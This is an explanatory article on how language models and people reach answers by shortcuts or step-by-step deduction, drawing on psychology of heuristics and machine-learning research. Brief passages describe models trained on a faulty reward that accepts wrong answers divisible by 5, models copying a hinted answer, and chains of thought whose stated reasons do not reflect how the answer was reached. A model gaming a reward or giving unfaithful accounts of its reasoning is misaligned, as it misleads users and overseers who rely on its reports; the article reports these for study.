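# Heuristic shortcuts and step-by-step deduction in language models: definitions and measurement

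## What is the difference between a shortcut and a deduction?

A shortcut and a step-by-step deduction differ in how a language model reaches an answer, not in whether the answer is right. A deduction reaches its conclusion through steps that each follow from the premises or from earlier steps. A shortcut skips those steps, for instance by guessing from a pattern, recalling a likely answer or following a surface cue in the question. Psychologists make a related distinction about people, but their boundary between the two does not always match the one machine-learning researchers use. Both fields have difficulty telling the two apart because they often produce the same answer.

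### Language models and chains of thought

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers set its internal numbers by training it to predict the next token across a very large body of text. To write a reply, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) describes the model as a function κ that maps a context x of at most L tokens to a probability distribution κ(· | x) over the vocabulary. The function contains no explicit rules of logic. According to Højer, when a model's output follows the rules of logic, it does so because the function reproduces regularities in the training data.

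A chain of thought is the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) dates the technique to 2022, when researchers found that models did better on simple logic and math problems if the prompt contained worked examples, or just an instruction to think step by step. In Højer's notation, this could help because every token the model writes becomes part of x, so all later runs of the function can use any intermediate result already written. Writing more tokens also adds computation, because the function runs once per token, whatever the token is.

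A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, so the user no longer has to ask for one. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first.

### One equation, three routes

An argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. A valid argument can have false premises; if its premises are all true, logicians call it sound. A derivation is a chain of valid steps from the information given in a problem to its answer.

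Suppose the problem is to find the positive number x for which x² + 3x − 40 = 0. Three solvers, who might be people or programs, answer it.

(a) The first uses the quadratic formula, which gives the solutions of any equation ax² + bx + c = 0 with a ≠ 0 as x = (−b ± √(b² − 4ac)) / 2a. Here b² − 4ac is 9 + 160 = 169, whose square root is 13, so x is (−3 + 13)/2 = 5 or (−3 − 13)/2 = −8. Since x is positive, it is 5.

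(b) The second tries whole numbers in order. The left-hand side is −36 for x = 1, then −30, −22, −12, and finally 0 for x = 5. The solver stops and answers 5.

(c) The third solver has seen many textbook equations, and 5 comes to mind. The solver checks that 25 + 15 − 40 = 0 and answers 5.

Route (a) is a derivation. Its last step has the form "A or B; not B; therefore A", which logicians call disjunctive syllogism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* gives the example of looking for a friend, Ann, who is either in the museum or at the concert. She is not in the museum, so she is at the concert. A solver could also derive the quadratic formula. The equation can be solved by rewriting it as x² + 3x = 40, adding 9/4 to both sides to get (x + 3/2)² = 169/4, and taking square roots. The same steps with letters in place of numbers give the general formula.

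A grader who only compares final answers with an answer key gives all three solvers full marks. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a quadratic equation. It compares using the quadratic formula with a botched derivation that reaches a wrong answer, and with enumeration or guessing that reaches the right one. Answer-only grading catches the botched derivation but may not distinguish the formula from enumeration or guessing.

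Checking the written steps for mistakes would not necessarily help either. Every line of arithmetic in route (b) is correct.

Real models seem able to use something like route (c). In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a small model answer competition-style math problems without any written reasoning, and collected its 64 most probable answers. Depending on the benchmark, the correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems. Including the correct answer among 64 candidates doesn't show that the model can identify it, but chance alone would do much worse on at least one of the four benchmarks, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and 64 random guesses would include the correct one only about 6% of the time. Mang and colleagues think memorization from training data probably contributes, though they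 don't claim it is the whole explanation.

### A guess can lead to a valid proof

The reasoning in (b) and (c) can be made as logically sound as that in (a). The check in (b) and (c) proves that 5 is a solution, but not that it is the only positive one. To prove that, the solver can add one line saying that x² + 3x − 40 increases as a positive x grows, so it can equal zero at most once. With that line added, the solver who guessed has a complete and valid proof that the answer is 5 without using the formula, and the proof is valid regardless of how the solver found 5.

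Ren and colleagues accordingly accept the testing of candidate roots where trial is an accepted method and the check is conclusive. (Whether a shortcut must also be invalid depends on whose definition one uses.)

An invalid argument can also reach a correct answer. Mang and colleagues give the example of reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the 6s. That answer is correct, but cancelling the 3s in 13/34 also gives 1/4, which is wrong.

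### Three things that "reasoning" can mean

It is hard to decide whether a model reasoned its way to an answer, partly because "reasoning" has several meanings. Højer complains that in language-model research the word now describes the format of the output rather than a logical process. Existing definitions do not help much. Højer quotes a 2023 survey by Huang and Chang that defines formal reasoning as a systematic process that follows rules, and informal reasoning as a less structured approach that relies on intuition and experience. Route (c) therefore counts as informal reasoning.

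It is more useful to separate three objects that a researcher might examine.

**The process** is what happens inside the solver between question and answer. In a language model, it is the computation that turns the context into the next token.

**The text** is what the solver writes down, including any chain of thought.

**The argument** is the structure of premises, steps and conclusion that the text sets out. Its validity doesn't depend on who wrote it or why.

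Philosophers distinguished the process of reasoning from the argument well before anyone needed the distinction for machines. "Reasoning is not argument or proof", wrote Harman (1984) in *Logic and Reasoning*; it is a procedure for revising one's beliefs. If certain premises imply a conclusion, it does not follow that a person who believes the premises should come to believe the conclusion. For example, if the quadratic is supposed to give the width of a cupboard in meters, a sensible person who validly derives x = 5 will suspect the equation. Some critics think Harman exaggerates the gap, since some formal logics model changes of belief, but even if the gap is modest, evidence about an argument is not by itself evidence about the process.

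The distinction between the reasoning process and the written text matters more for language models than for people. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, distinguishes among the content of the written trace, the internal states that carry a model's intermediate commitments, and the amount of computation. Asking for a chain of thought changes both the text and the amount of computation, so if a model starts solving quadratics once it writes out the formula, the improvement could come from the formula or from the hundred extra runs of the model needed to write it. Wang argues that researchers should treat the internal states as the default object of study, but offers this as a working hypothesis that better-controlled experiments could overturn.

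The quadratic shows how freely the three objects come apart. In every row of this table the final answer is 5.

| Process | Text | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Works through the formula | The formula, step by step | Valid |
| Recalls 5 | The formula, step by step | Valid |
| Recalls 5 | "5 fits, so the answer is 5" | Incomplete: does not rule out other positive solutions |
| Tries 1 to 5 | The trials, plus the line on why only one positive number can fit | Valid |
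| Works through the formula | "5" | None given |

The texts in the first two rows are identical, so even an expert couldn't tell from them which solver used the formula and which remembered the answer and added an argument for it. Researchers call the degree to which a chain of thought reflects the process behind the answer its faithfulness. The argument in the second row is flawless but not faithful at all, because the solver didn't use it to reach the answer.

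Outsiders often have the further problem that the text they see may not be what the model wrote. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI has not published raw chains of thought from its reasoning models since it introduced the models in 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have the same policy.

Different tests examine different things. Changing the numbers in a problem tests the model's process indirectly, through the effect on its answers, while reading its internal activations tests the process more directly. Deleting or altering parts of a chain of thought shows how much the answer depends on that text. A person or program that labels a finished solution is judging the written argument, so any claim about the process based on that label is an inference.

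### Why the route matters

The distinction matters in practice mainly because different routes succeed on different problems. If the 40 in the equation is changed to 41, the formula gives x = (−3 + √173)/2, or about 5.08. A solver who tries only whole numbers will never find this solution, and the remembered answer of 5 no longer satisfies the equation.

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) report similar experimental evidence, also from equations, in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*. They trained versions of a small model on problems such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. One version learned to write each operation ("subtract 10 from both sides") followed by the resulting equation, another wrote only the operations, and a third wrote only the answer. On new problems, they were right 97.3%, 58.7% and 56.4% of the time, respectively, so listing the operations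 without the equations was only 2.3 percentage points more accurate than answering directly. The version that wrote the equations stayed mostly accurate on problems of up to 12 operations, the longest in its training, and declined markedly only beyond that. The version that left out the equations lost accuracy quickly as problems got longer.

Nadgir and colleagues also scored the steps separately from the answers. Incorrect steps accompanied 16.6% of the correct answers when there were no intermediate equations, and none when there was an equation after every step. They conclude that pattern recognition and step-by-step reasoning are two ends of a spectrum, and that the form of the training data largely determines where a model falls on it. The results count somewhat against Højer's view that language models are pattern matchers and not genuine reasoners, since the same kind of next-token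 training produced behavior near both ends.

However, the more deductive version, which wrote out its equations, became the less accurate of the two when the experimenters inserted random operations into the written steps, because it tended to carry an error forward. The other version often reached the right answer despite errors in its derivation.

How a model reaches its answers also affects what its benchmark score means. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with reference answers, and the usual score is the share a model gets right. Ren and colleagues point out that reading this score as a measure of skill assumes that each correct answer exercised the skill the problem was designed to measure. If every quadratic on a test has a small whole-number solution, a model can score 100% by trying small whole numbers until one works. That score would be rather poor evidence that the model can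 solve quadratics in general.

Another question is whether anyone can rely on what a model writes about its own answer. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that people want "the right answer for the right reason", so that they can trust these systems. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, whose reasoning model solved a famous open mathematical problem in May 2026, finds it more productive to discuss what the models can do than to discount it because of how they do it. Bubeck has a point for problems like that one, because mathematicians can check the proof, and a valid proof stands however the model found it. Anyone can likewise check the answer 5 by putting it into the equation. But many questions people ask a model have no such check, and the written reasons may be most of what a user has to go on. If those reasons had little to do with how the model reached its answer, they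 give the user little help in judging whether to believe it.

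## What counts as heuristic thinking in people?

Psychologists still do not agree on exactly what a heuristic is, but all the main definitions describe a low-effort way of looking for an answer that is not guaranteed to find the right one. Psychologists disagree about whether people use heuristics knowingly, how often heuristics lead to errors, and whether relying on them is irrational.

### Heuristics as a way to search

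The classical theory of rational choice requires a person to know every possible outcome of each option and to rank all those outcomes consistently. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, found no evidence that people can do this in choices of any complexity, and proposed a less demanding procedure. Instead of giving each outcome a precise value, the person classes it as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The person then picks out some satisfactory outcomes and looks for an option whose possible outcomes are all among them. Such an option is sure to turn out well enough, but a better one may exist, and the search may find nothing.

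Simon thought chess players choose a move by looking for one that leads to clearly won positions. Eight moves by each side allow roughly 10²⁴ legal sequences. When he used this procedure on two real positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 sequences in each.

In his Nobel lecture *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon called this satisficing. A person decides how good an option has to be and takes the first one that is good enough. The solver in the previous section who tried 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in the quadratic equation did much the same. Simon held that people may adopt such simplifications deliberately, and that doing so is rational when time and computing power are limited. He noted that the economist Gary Becker used "irrational" for any departure from maximizing utility, which would cover all satisficing.

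Heuristic search can also produce strict proofs. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) describes the Logic Theorist, a program that looked for proofs in symbolic logic. It attempted substitutions only in known theorems that resembled the target, about 10% of them, and judged resemblance by surface features such as the number of distinct variables. But it accepted a proof only if every step followed the rules of inference, so a bad cue could make it miss a proof but not accept a false one. It proved 38 of 52 theorems from a standard textbook, many in under a minute. The best exhaustive method that Newell and colleagues could devise would have taken hundreds or thousands of years to prove theorems that the program proved in minutes.

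Newell had earlier taken a class with the mathematician George Polya, according to Laird and Rosenbloom (1992), in *The Research of Allen Newell*. Polya (1945), in *How to Solve It*, used "heuristic" in an older sense, "serving to discover". Polya's heuristics are pieces of advice that a solver follows on purpose, such as drawing a figure or thinking of a familiar problem with the same unknown. (Some researchers now use categories based on Polya's to label text written by language models.)

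One of Polya's examples starts from the chance observation that 1³ + 2³ + 3³ + 4³ = 100 = 10². Trying other cases gives the squares of 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, which suggests that the sum of the first n cubes is always (1 + 2 + … + n)², or [n(n + 1)/2]². So far this is a guess. To prove it, Polya checks that moving from n to n + 1 adds the right amount to the formula:

[(n + 1)(n + 2)/2]² − [n(n + 1)/2]² = (n + 1)²(4n + 4)/4 = (n + 1)³

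Someone who checks that a formula holds for n = 1 and claims this proves it for every n is presenting a guess as a proof. Polya welcomed guessing, which he compared to the scaffolding around a building, but he objected when people "sell heuristic reasoning for rigorous proof."

### Heuristics known by their errors

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave "heuristic" its most familiar meaning. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), they proposed that people answer hard questions about probability by making an easier judgment instead. When people are asked whether a shy, tidy man is more likely to be a librarian or a farmer, they judge how closely he resembles a typical librarian and neglect the much larger number of farmers. Tversky and Kahneman called this the representativeness heuristic. Another is the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common something is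 by how easily examples come to mind.

People don't usually notice themselves making this kind of substitution, so Tversky and Kahneman inferred it from the errors it should cause. In one experiment, participants read short descriptions of people drawn from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and estimated the probability that each was an engineer. Some participants were told that the group had 70 engineers, others that it had 30. By Bayes' rule, the odds that someone is an engineer are the odds before reading the description multiplied by the strength of the evidence in it. Both sets of participants had the same evidence, so their odds should have differed by a factor of (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4, but their estimates were nearly identical. Even when a description was written to give no clue to the person's profession, of a man named Dick who was well liked and promised to be successful,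 both sets put the probability at 0.5. With no description, they correctly answered 0.7 and 0.3, so they did know how to use the proportions.

Some of these errors mix calculation with guessing. One group of high school students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and another had the same time to estimate the product written from 1 up to 8. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, while the correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that the students multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upward too little.

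Tversky and Kahneman considered these heuristics "quite useful" in general, and found that people with statistical training also made such errors when they thought intuitively. But most of their questions were what this field calls conflict items, which are problems designed so that a heuristic and correct deduction lead to different answers. Researchers can use such problems to show that people use a heuristic, but not to measure how often it misleads people elsewhere.

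### Heuristics that beat fuller methods

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and collaborators asked instead when a heuristic works well. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) describes how an ant estimates the size of a possible nest site. The ant runs around inside for a fixed time, leaving a scent trail, then later returns and does so again. The more often it crosses the old trail, the smaller the nest. Two random paths of lengths L₁ and L₂ on a floor of area A cross about 2L₁L₂/(πA) times on average, so halving the area should double the crossings, and the measured ratio was 1.96.

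Gigerenzer defines a heuristic as a strategy that ignores part of the available information. A standard example, take-the-best, can be used to guess which of two cities is larger. It checks cues, such as whether a city is a capital, starting with those that have been most reliable. It chooses based on the first cue that distinguishes the two cities and ignores the rest. In 1999, Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best with multiple regression, which weighs all the cues together, on 20 real data sets. Regression was right 77% of the time on the data used to fit it, compared with 75% for take-the-best. On new data, take-the-best was right 71% of the time and regression 68%, even though take-the-best used an average of only 2.4 cues, compared with 7.7 for regression.

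Statistics offers an explanation. The expected squared error of a prediction is the sum of three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is error from a method's built-in assumptions, and variance is error from its sensitivity to the particular sample it learned from. A simple rule usually has more bias and less variance than a complex one, which can make its total error lower on small samples. Gigerenzer and Brighton conclude that a biased mind can handle uncertainty better than an unbiased one that uses more resources.

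Even so, discarding information isn't necessarily the best policy. Parpart, Jones and Love proved in 2018 that take-the-best is equivalent to an extreme case of Bayesian inference, with ordinary regression at the opposite extreme. In all their simulations, methods between the two did better than either because they gave weak information less weight without discarding it. Take-the-best is still a very good rule for how little effort it takes.

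In the table, "rational" means rational by the standard of the researchers in that row.

| | Do people use it knowingly? | Does it cause errors? | Is it rational? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | They can | It may miss the best option | Yes, given limited time and computing power |
| Polya | Yes | The guess may be wrong, so it needs a proof | Yes, if nobody mistakes it for a proof |
| Tversky and Kahneman | Usually not | Yes, predictable ones, though it usually works | Its errors break the rules of probability |
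| Gigerenzer | Sometimes | Sometimes fewer than fuller methods | Yes, where it suits the environment |

A researcher who reports that someone "used a heuristic" might therefore mean that the person made a mistake, sensibly saved effort, or worked out the first part of a proof.

### Are there two kinds of thinking?

Many psychologists place heuristics within dual-process theory, the view that people have two types of thinking, one fast and effortless and the other slower and more effortful. De Neys, in *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, traces the theory's prominence in research to the 1960s. Kahneman later popularized it, calling the two types System 1 and System 2. Evans (2008) reviewed the field and found that theorists described the types in very similar ways, typically listing the first as fast, automatic and unconscious and the second as slow, controlled and conscious.

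Theorists differ on how the two types of thinking interact. Some believe they run in parallel. Others believe fast thinking supplies a default answer, which slower thinking may change. Evans explains this second view, usually called default-interventionism, in *Dual Process Theories of Thinking and Reasoning*.

Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, defend a narrower version. They distinguish Type 1 from Type 2 thinking by the use of working memory, the limited store in which people hold and manipulate information for a few seconds. Type 2 thinking needs working memory, while Type 1 thinking runs without it once something triggers it. Differences in speed, awareness and accuracy often accompany the two types but do not define them. For example, a person finding the square root of 169 is using Type 2 thinking if they keep the number in mind while they look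 for the answer, but not if the answer simply occurs to them.

By this definition, a heuristic can be Type 1 or Type 2. Someone who consciously applies take-the-best, checking one cue after another, is using Type 2 thinking because this requires working memory. A Type 1 answer can also be correct, as when an adult sees 2 + 2 and immediately thinks of 4.

One of the two main criticisms of dual-process theory is that the features on the usual lists do not go together. Keren and Schul argued in 2009 that nobody had shown that they do, and Melnikoff and Bargh developed the argument further in 2018. If a process can be conscious or not, intended or not, controllable or not, and efficient or not, there are 16 possible combinations, and a theory of two types leads us to expect mostly two of them. But skilled typists type quickly and with little effort even though they intend to type and can stop.

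The other objection is that intuitive and deliberate judgments may follow the same rules, as Kruglanski and Gigerenzer argued in 2011. For example, a ball player can catch a fly ball by running so that the angle of gaze stays constant. Many players do this without knowing it, and a coach could teach the same rule as an explicit instruction.

Evans and Stanovich reply that critics have attacked dual-process theories as if there were one generic version, and that some objections apply only to particular theories. Pennycook and colleagues (2018) likewise answered Melnikoff and Bargh that current theorists had explicitly rejected the assumption under attack. This seems a good answer to the first objection, because a definition based on a single feature does not require the other features to occur with it. But if working memory is all that defines Type 2 thinking, knowing that someone used Type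 2 thinking tells us much less about whether the thinking was slow, conscious or correct.

The reply to Kruglanski and Gigerenzer is less complete. Two processes can follow the same rule and still differ in whether they need working memory, so the definition still holds. But Kruglanski, in the commentary *Only One?* (2013), objected that default-interventionism resembles the single-process theory it is meant to replace. If people start with an easy rule and move to harder ones when they have the time and motivation, there may be only one kind of thinking, done with more or less effort.

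### Tests that set a quick answer against a correct one

One of the best-known tests uses syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion. In a 1983 study by Evans, Barston and Pollard, students judged whether conclusions followed from their premises, regardless of whether the conclusions were true. One problem had the premises that no nutritional things are inexpensive and that some vitamin tablets are inexpensive. Its conclusion, that some vitamin tablets are not nutritional, follows but is hard to believe. Another had the premises that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. Its conclusion, that some addictive things are not cigarettes, is true but does not follow, because the premises allow every addictive thing to be an expensive cigarette.

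The table gives the share of conclusions that the students accepted as valid.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

The students were clearly sensitive to logic, but their beliefs mattered more, especially when the argument was invalid. Psychologists call this belief bias. Some of it may come from how people respond rather than how they reason. Dube, Rotello and Heit, who also collected confidence ratings, argued in 2010 that a believable conclusion makes people readier to answer "valid" without making them worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

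Later experiments tied belief bias to time and working memory. Evans and Curtis-Holmes found in 2005 that it grew when people had to answer within 10 seconds. In a 2006 study, De Neys had people remember a pattern of dots while they reasoned. The extra task led to more errors when logic and belief conflicted, but not when they agreed. Evans and Stanovich's definition predicts this result, but so does a single-process theory in which harder rules take more capacity.

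The Cognitive Reflection Test, which Frederick published in 2005, has three questions. In the most famous one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents. The correct answer is 5 cents, because if the ball costs x dollars, then x + (x + 1) = 1.10. Of 3,428 people who took the test, 33% got every question wrong and 17% got all three right. Even at MIT, fewer than half the students had a perfect score.

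People do much better on a version in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more. The algebra is the same and the numbers are more awkward, so much of the first version's difficulty must come from the tempting answer. Frederick also noticed that people working on paper sometimes crossed out 10 cents and wrote 5 cents, but never the reverse.

A correct final answer to such a problem does not show whether the person first had a wrong intuition and overruled it. In the two-response method, which Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook introduced in 2011, participants give the first answer that occurs to them, then take as long as they like to give a final one. Bago and De Neys made it harder to deliberate over the first answer by setting a deadline of a few seconds and having people remember a dot pattern at the same time.

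Bago and De Neys found that many people who ended with the right answer had been right from the start, in 2017 with syllogisms and problems like the engineers and lawyers, and in 2019 in seven studies of the bat and ball. Most people got the bat and ball wrong both at first and at the end. The findings conflict with the idea that correct reasoning usually means overruling an intuition, which implies that most people who end with the right answer begin with a wrong one. De Neys thinks practice makes simple logical principles automatic, so fast thinking can suggest the logical answer as well as the tempting one.

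This result calls for caution for two reasons. First, a deadline and a memory task limit deliberation but can't rule it out. Second, a fast correct answer may not come from logic. Ghasemi and colleagues (2022) reported that people's apparent intuitions about validity responded to surface features that usually accompany validity, and appeared even for invalid arguments with those features. If that is right, some "logical intuitions" are themselves shortcuts. Sherman and Klein (2023), commenting on De Neys's theory, argue that researchers must test which features a process has instead of assuming that the features always occur together.

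Process dissociation is a statistical method that estimates the influence of logic and belief separately. It does not require a first answer, but it too uses only people's answers.

### Can people report how they solved a problem?

People's accounts of how they reached an answer may not show how they actually reached it. Newell and colleagues compared their program's printed record of its attempts with what people said as they thought aloud while solving a problem. They treated thinking aloud as a form of behavior, like circling an answer on a test, and treated the question of what it reveals about the underlying process as separate.

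Ericsson and Simon argued in 1980, and in a later book, that people can say aloud what is in their working memory without much disturbing their thinking, although it may slow them down. Asking people to explain their thinking is different, because they may have to work out reasons they did not have in mind before. A 2011 meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best supports this. Across 94 comparisons with nearly 3,500 participants, simply thinking aloud had essentially no effect on performance (a correlation of −0.03), while describing or explaining one's thoughts improved it.

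The same theory implies that thinking aloud reveals deductions better than it reveals shortcuts. A person who works through the quadratic formula has each intermediate result in mind and can say it, while a person who remembers the answer can report only "5". An observer who hears only "5" can't easily tell whether the person remembered it or derived it silently.

People may also give reasons that had little to do with their choice. In a study that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the pair on the far right. When asked why, none of them mentioned its position. Ericsson and Simon would not expect people to answer questions about causes accurately after the fact, so the result is evidence against asking people afterwards why they did something, but not against having them think aloud.

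Strategy reports that people give after each problem lie somewhere in between, and some of the best evidence about them comes from arithmetic. Earlier researchers had noticed that the time young children take to add two numbers rises with the smaller number, and inferred that children start from the larger number and count up, so that 6 + 3 becomes "6, 7, 8, 9". In a study published in 1987, Siegler asked children in kindergarten and first and second grade how they had solved each problem. The children reported five approaches, including counting everything from 1, remembering the answer and guessing. They reported counting up from the larger number on only 36% of trials.

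Averaging had hidden the variety. Suppose counting up takes a + bm seconds, where m is the smaller number, and all other methods take c seconds on average. If children count up on 36% of trials, their average time is

0.36(a + bm) + 0.64c

which is still a straight line in m. A researcher who looked only at the averages could easily conclude that every child always counted up. When Siegler separated the trials, the smaller number explained 86% of the variation in solution times where children had reported counting up from the larger number, and less than 40% for each of the other methods. The reports were therefore informative, since they picked out the trials on which the times behaved as counting up predicts. Adults also vary their methods, including on logic problems, where Van der Henst and colleagues found several strategies for reasoning about "and", "or" and "if".

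But people's reports of their methods depend on how the experimenter asks. Kirk and Ashcraft tested adults on simple arithmetic in 2001, and worded the instructions to suggest either that people normally remember the answers or that they often work them out. The reports shifted in the suggested direction. Solution times also changed, so the instructions may have altered how people solved the problems, not only how they described it. Researchers can expose false descriptions by matching reports to solution times, as Siegler did, but they can't learn from this which methods people would have used if nobody had asked.

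## What counts as a shortcut in a machine?

Some machine-learning researchers use "shortcut" to mean a fault, a rule that works on familiar data and fails elsewhere, while others use it to mean a skill, a quick method that a good mathematician would look for. They compare a solution with different things, such as new data, a longer calculation or the purpose of a test, so a correct solution can be a shortcut under one definition but not another.

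### Rules that fail on unfamiliar data

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. A decision rule is any way of getting from an input to an output. Many rules give the right outputs for a network's training examples. Fewer also work on new examples from the same source, which most benchmarks use, and fewer still work on data that differ systematically from the training data. A shortcut works on new examples from the same source but fails on the systematically different data, while the intended solution works on both.

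Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star in the training pictures was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved, because it had learned to classify them by position rather than appearance. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but did much worse on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognize which hospital took the scan, for instance from a metal token in the picture, and this helped it predict pneumonia because rates of the disease differed between hospitals.

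Whether a rule is a shortcut depends on which new data the researcher tests it on. The moons were also smaller than the stars, so a network could have told them apart by counting white pixels. That rule still works when the shapes change position, but fails when their sizes vary. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", although people often have clear expectations about it.

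They also adapt a rule from animal psychology, that researchers should never credit a machine with a high-level ability if shortcut learning can adequately explain what it did. Their example is rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling similar colors apart, but were actually smelling the paint. The rule is a sensible default for a surprising benchmark score, but it doesn't help much once a model has passed several different tests and people disagree about whether a shortcut could still explain the results.

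Researchers still use "shortcut" in roughly this way for language models. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of how language models carry out multi-step reasoning, describes shortcuts as correlations or surface heuristics that mimic reasoning without the underlying computation. One example worked on problems with a fixed template, but performance collapsed when the premises came in random order, even though their order doesn't affect whether a deduction is valid. The survey's description adds a second condition, that a shortcut skips the underlying computation, which is separate because a rule could do this and still work everywhere.

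This kind of definition can't classify a single solution, because a decision rule covers many inputs. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) classify single solutions in two ways. In one test, they add a hint to a math problem, saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a certain number, and the number is correct. If the model gets the problem right with the hint and wrong without it, they count the solution written with the hint as a shortcut. They also trained models with a faulty reward that accepted any answer that was correct or divisible by 5. For these models, a solution is a shortcut if its answer is divisible by 5 but wrong.

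This test is easy to apply, but it misclassifies some solutions. If a model copies the professor's answer to a problem it could have solved anyway, the solution doesn't count as a shortcut, because the model still answers correctly without the hint. A model that solves a problem half the time may fail the second attempt by chance, and then a legitimate first solution counts as a shortcut. With the faulty reward, every shortcut is a wrong answer, and an ordinary arithmetic mistake counts as a shortcut if the result ends in 0 or 5.

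### Matching pieces of old calculations

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked in *Faith and Fate* whether a model's correct answers came from a general procedure or from similar examples in its training data. They drew each calculation as a graph, with an arrow from each number to the numbers computed from it. In 7 × 49, for example, 7 × 9 gives 63, so the solver writes 3 and carries 6. Then 7 × 4 gives 28, adding 6 gives 34, and the answer is 343. The "full computation" behind the 34 is the fragment of the graph containing everything that led to it. If a model trained on 7 × 349, its training data already included that whole fragment, because both calculations start with the same steps.

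Dziri and colleagues proposed that models solve problems by matching such fragments, without necessarily learning a procedure that works for all numbers. They trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. The fragments behind its correct answers appeared in the training data much more often than those behind its wrong answers.

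That last finding is a correlation. Common fragments may also be easier, so a model that had learned the general procedure imperfectly could show the same pattern. The experiments are also old. GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time, and we can infer little about current systems from such scores. But their definition doesn't depend on the scores, because it classifies a solution by where the model got the pieces.

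Dziri and colleagues also looked for parts of an answer that a model could predict from parts of the question. They measured this with relative information gain:

(H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about one digit of the answer, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows certain digits of the question. The result is 0 if those digits don't help predict the answer digit and 1 if they determine it. It is 1 for the last digit of a product, which depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. For example, a number ending in 7 times a number ending in 9 always ends in 3. The first digits of the two numbers help less in predicting the first digit of the product. Both 23 × 41 = 943 and 29 × 49 = 1,421 multiply a number starting with 2 by one starting with 4, but the products start with 9 and 1.

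Dziri and colleagues treat both regularities as surface patterns that let a model produce part of an answer without multi-step reasoning. The last-digit rule never fails, so it is not a shortcut by Geirhos and colleagues' definition. Long multiplication finds the last digit the same way, so a model that used the rule would skip no steps in finding that digit. However, getting the last digit right is no evidence that the model could find the others.

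### Saving work

Other researchers call a method a shortcut because it is short, whether or not it ever fails. The most precise definition of this kind comes from Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*. An automaton is a simple machine that changes state as it reads symbols. After symbol number t, its state is

qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

where σₜ is the symbol and δ is the rule for changing state. A light with a switch is an automaton with two states, on and off, and two symbols, "press" and "do nothing".

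The obvious way to find the state after T symbols is to apply the rule T times. Liu and colleagues studied transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, which process their input in a fixed number of layers. They define a shortcut as a series of networks, one for each length T, that always give the right states and whose number of layers grows more slowly than T. For the light, a network can count the presses and check whether the total is odd, which takes one layer. For any automaton with a finite number of states, a network can combine the effects of each pair of neighboring symbols, then of each pair of pairs, and so on. A sequence of 1,024 symbols then needs about 10 rounds of combining instead of 1,024 applications of the rule.

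A shortcut in this sense is correct by definition. But the ones that transformers learned in Liu and colleagues' experiments did poorly on data unlike their training data, including sequences of new lengths. So even when a quick method is correct in theory, the version a network learns can also be a shortcut in Geirhos and colleagues' sense.

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Break the Chain*, wanted models to take more shortcuts. They argued that researchers who treat shortcuts only as misleading correlations overlook how people use them to save effort. They collected 449 problems, each with a shortcut solution and a step-by-step one. Their mathematical shortcuts include substitution and simplification, which can be exact, and approximation and reasoning from a special case, which can give wrong answers.

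Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SenseMath*, use a similar definition for a benchmark of arithmetic problems. A shortcut is a strategy that "exploits numerical structure to simplify or bypass standard step-by-step computation." One of their examples is

98 × 34 = 100 × 34 − 2 × 34 = 3,400 − 68 = 3,332

This route needs only doubling 34 and one subtraction, whereas long multiplication would need four one-digit products, with carrying and adding. The saving has to be real. Rounding 5,374 × 2,169 to 5,400 × 2,200 doesn't qualify because it leaves another multi-digit multiplication.

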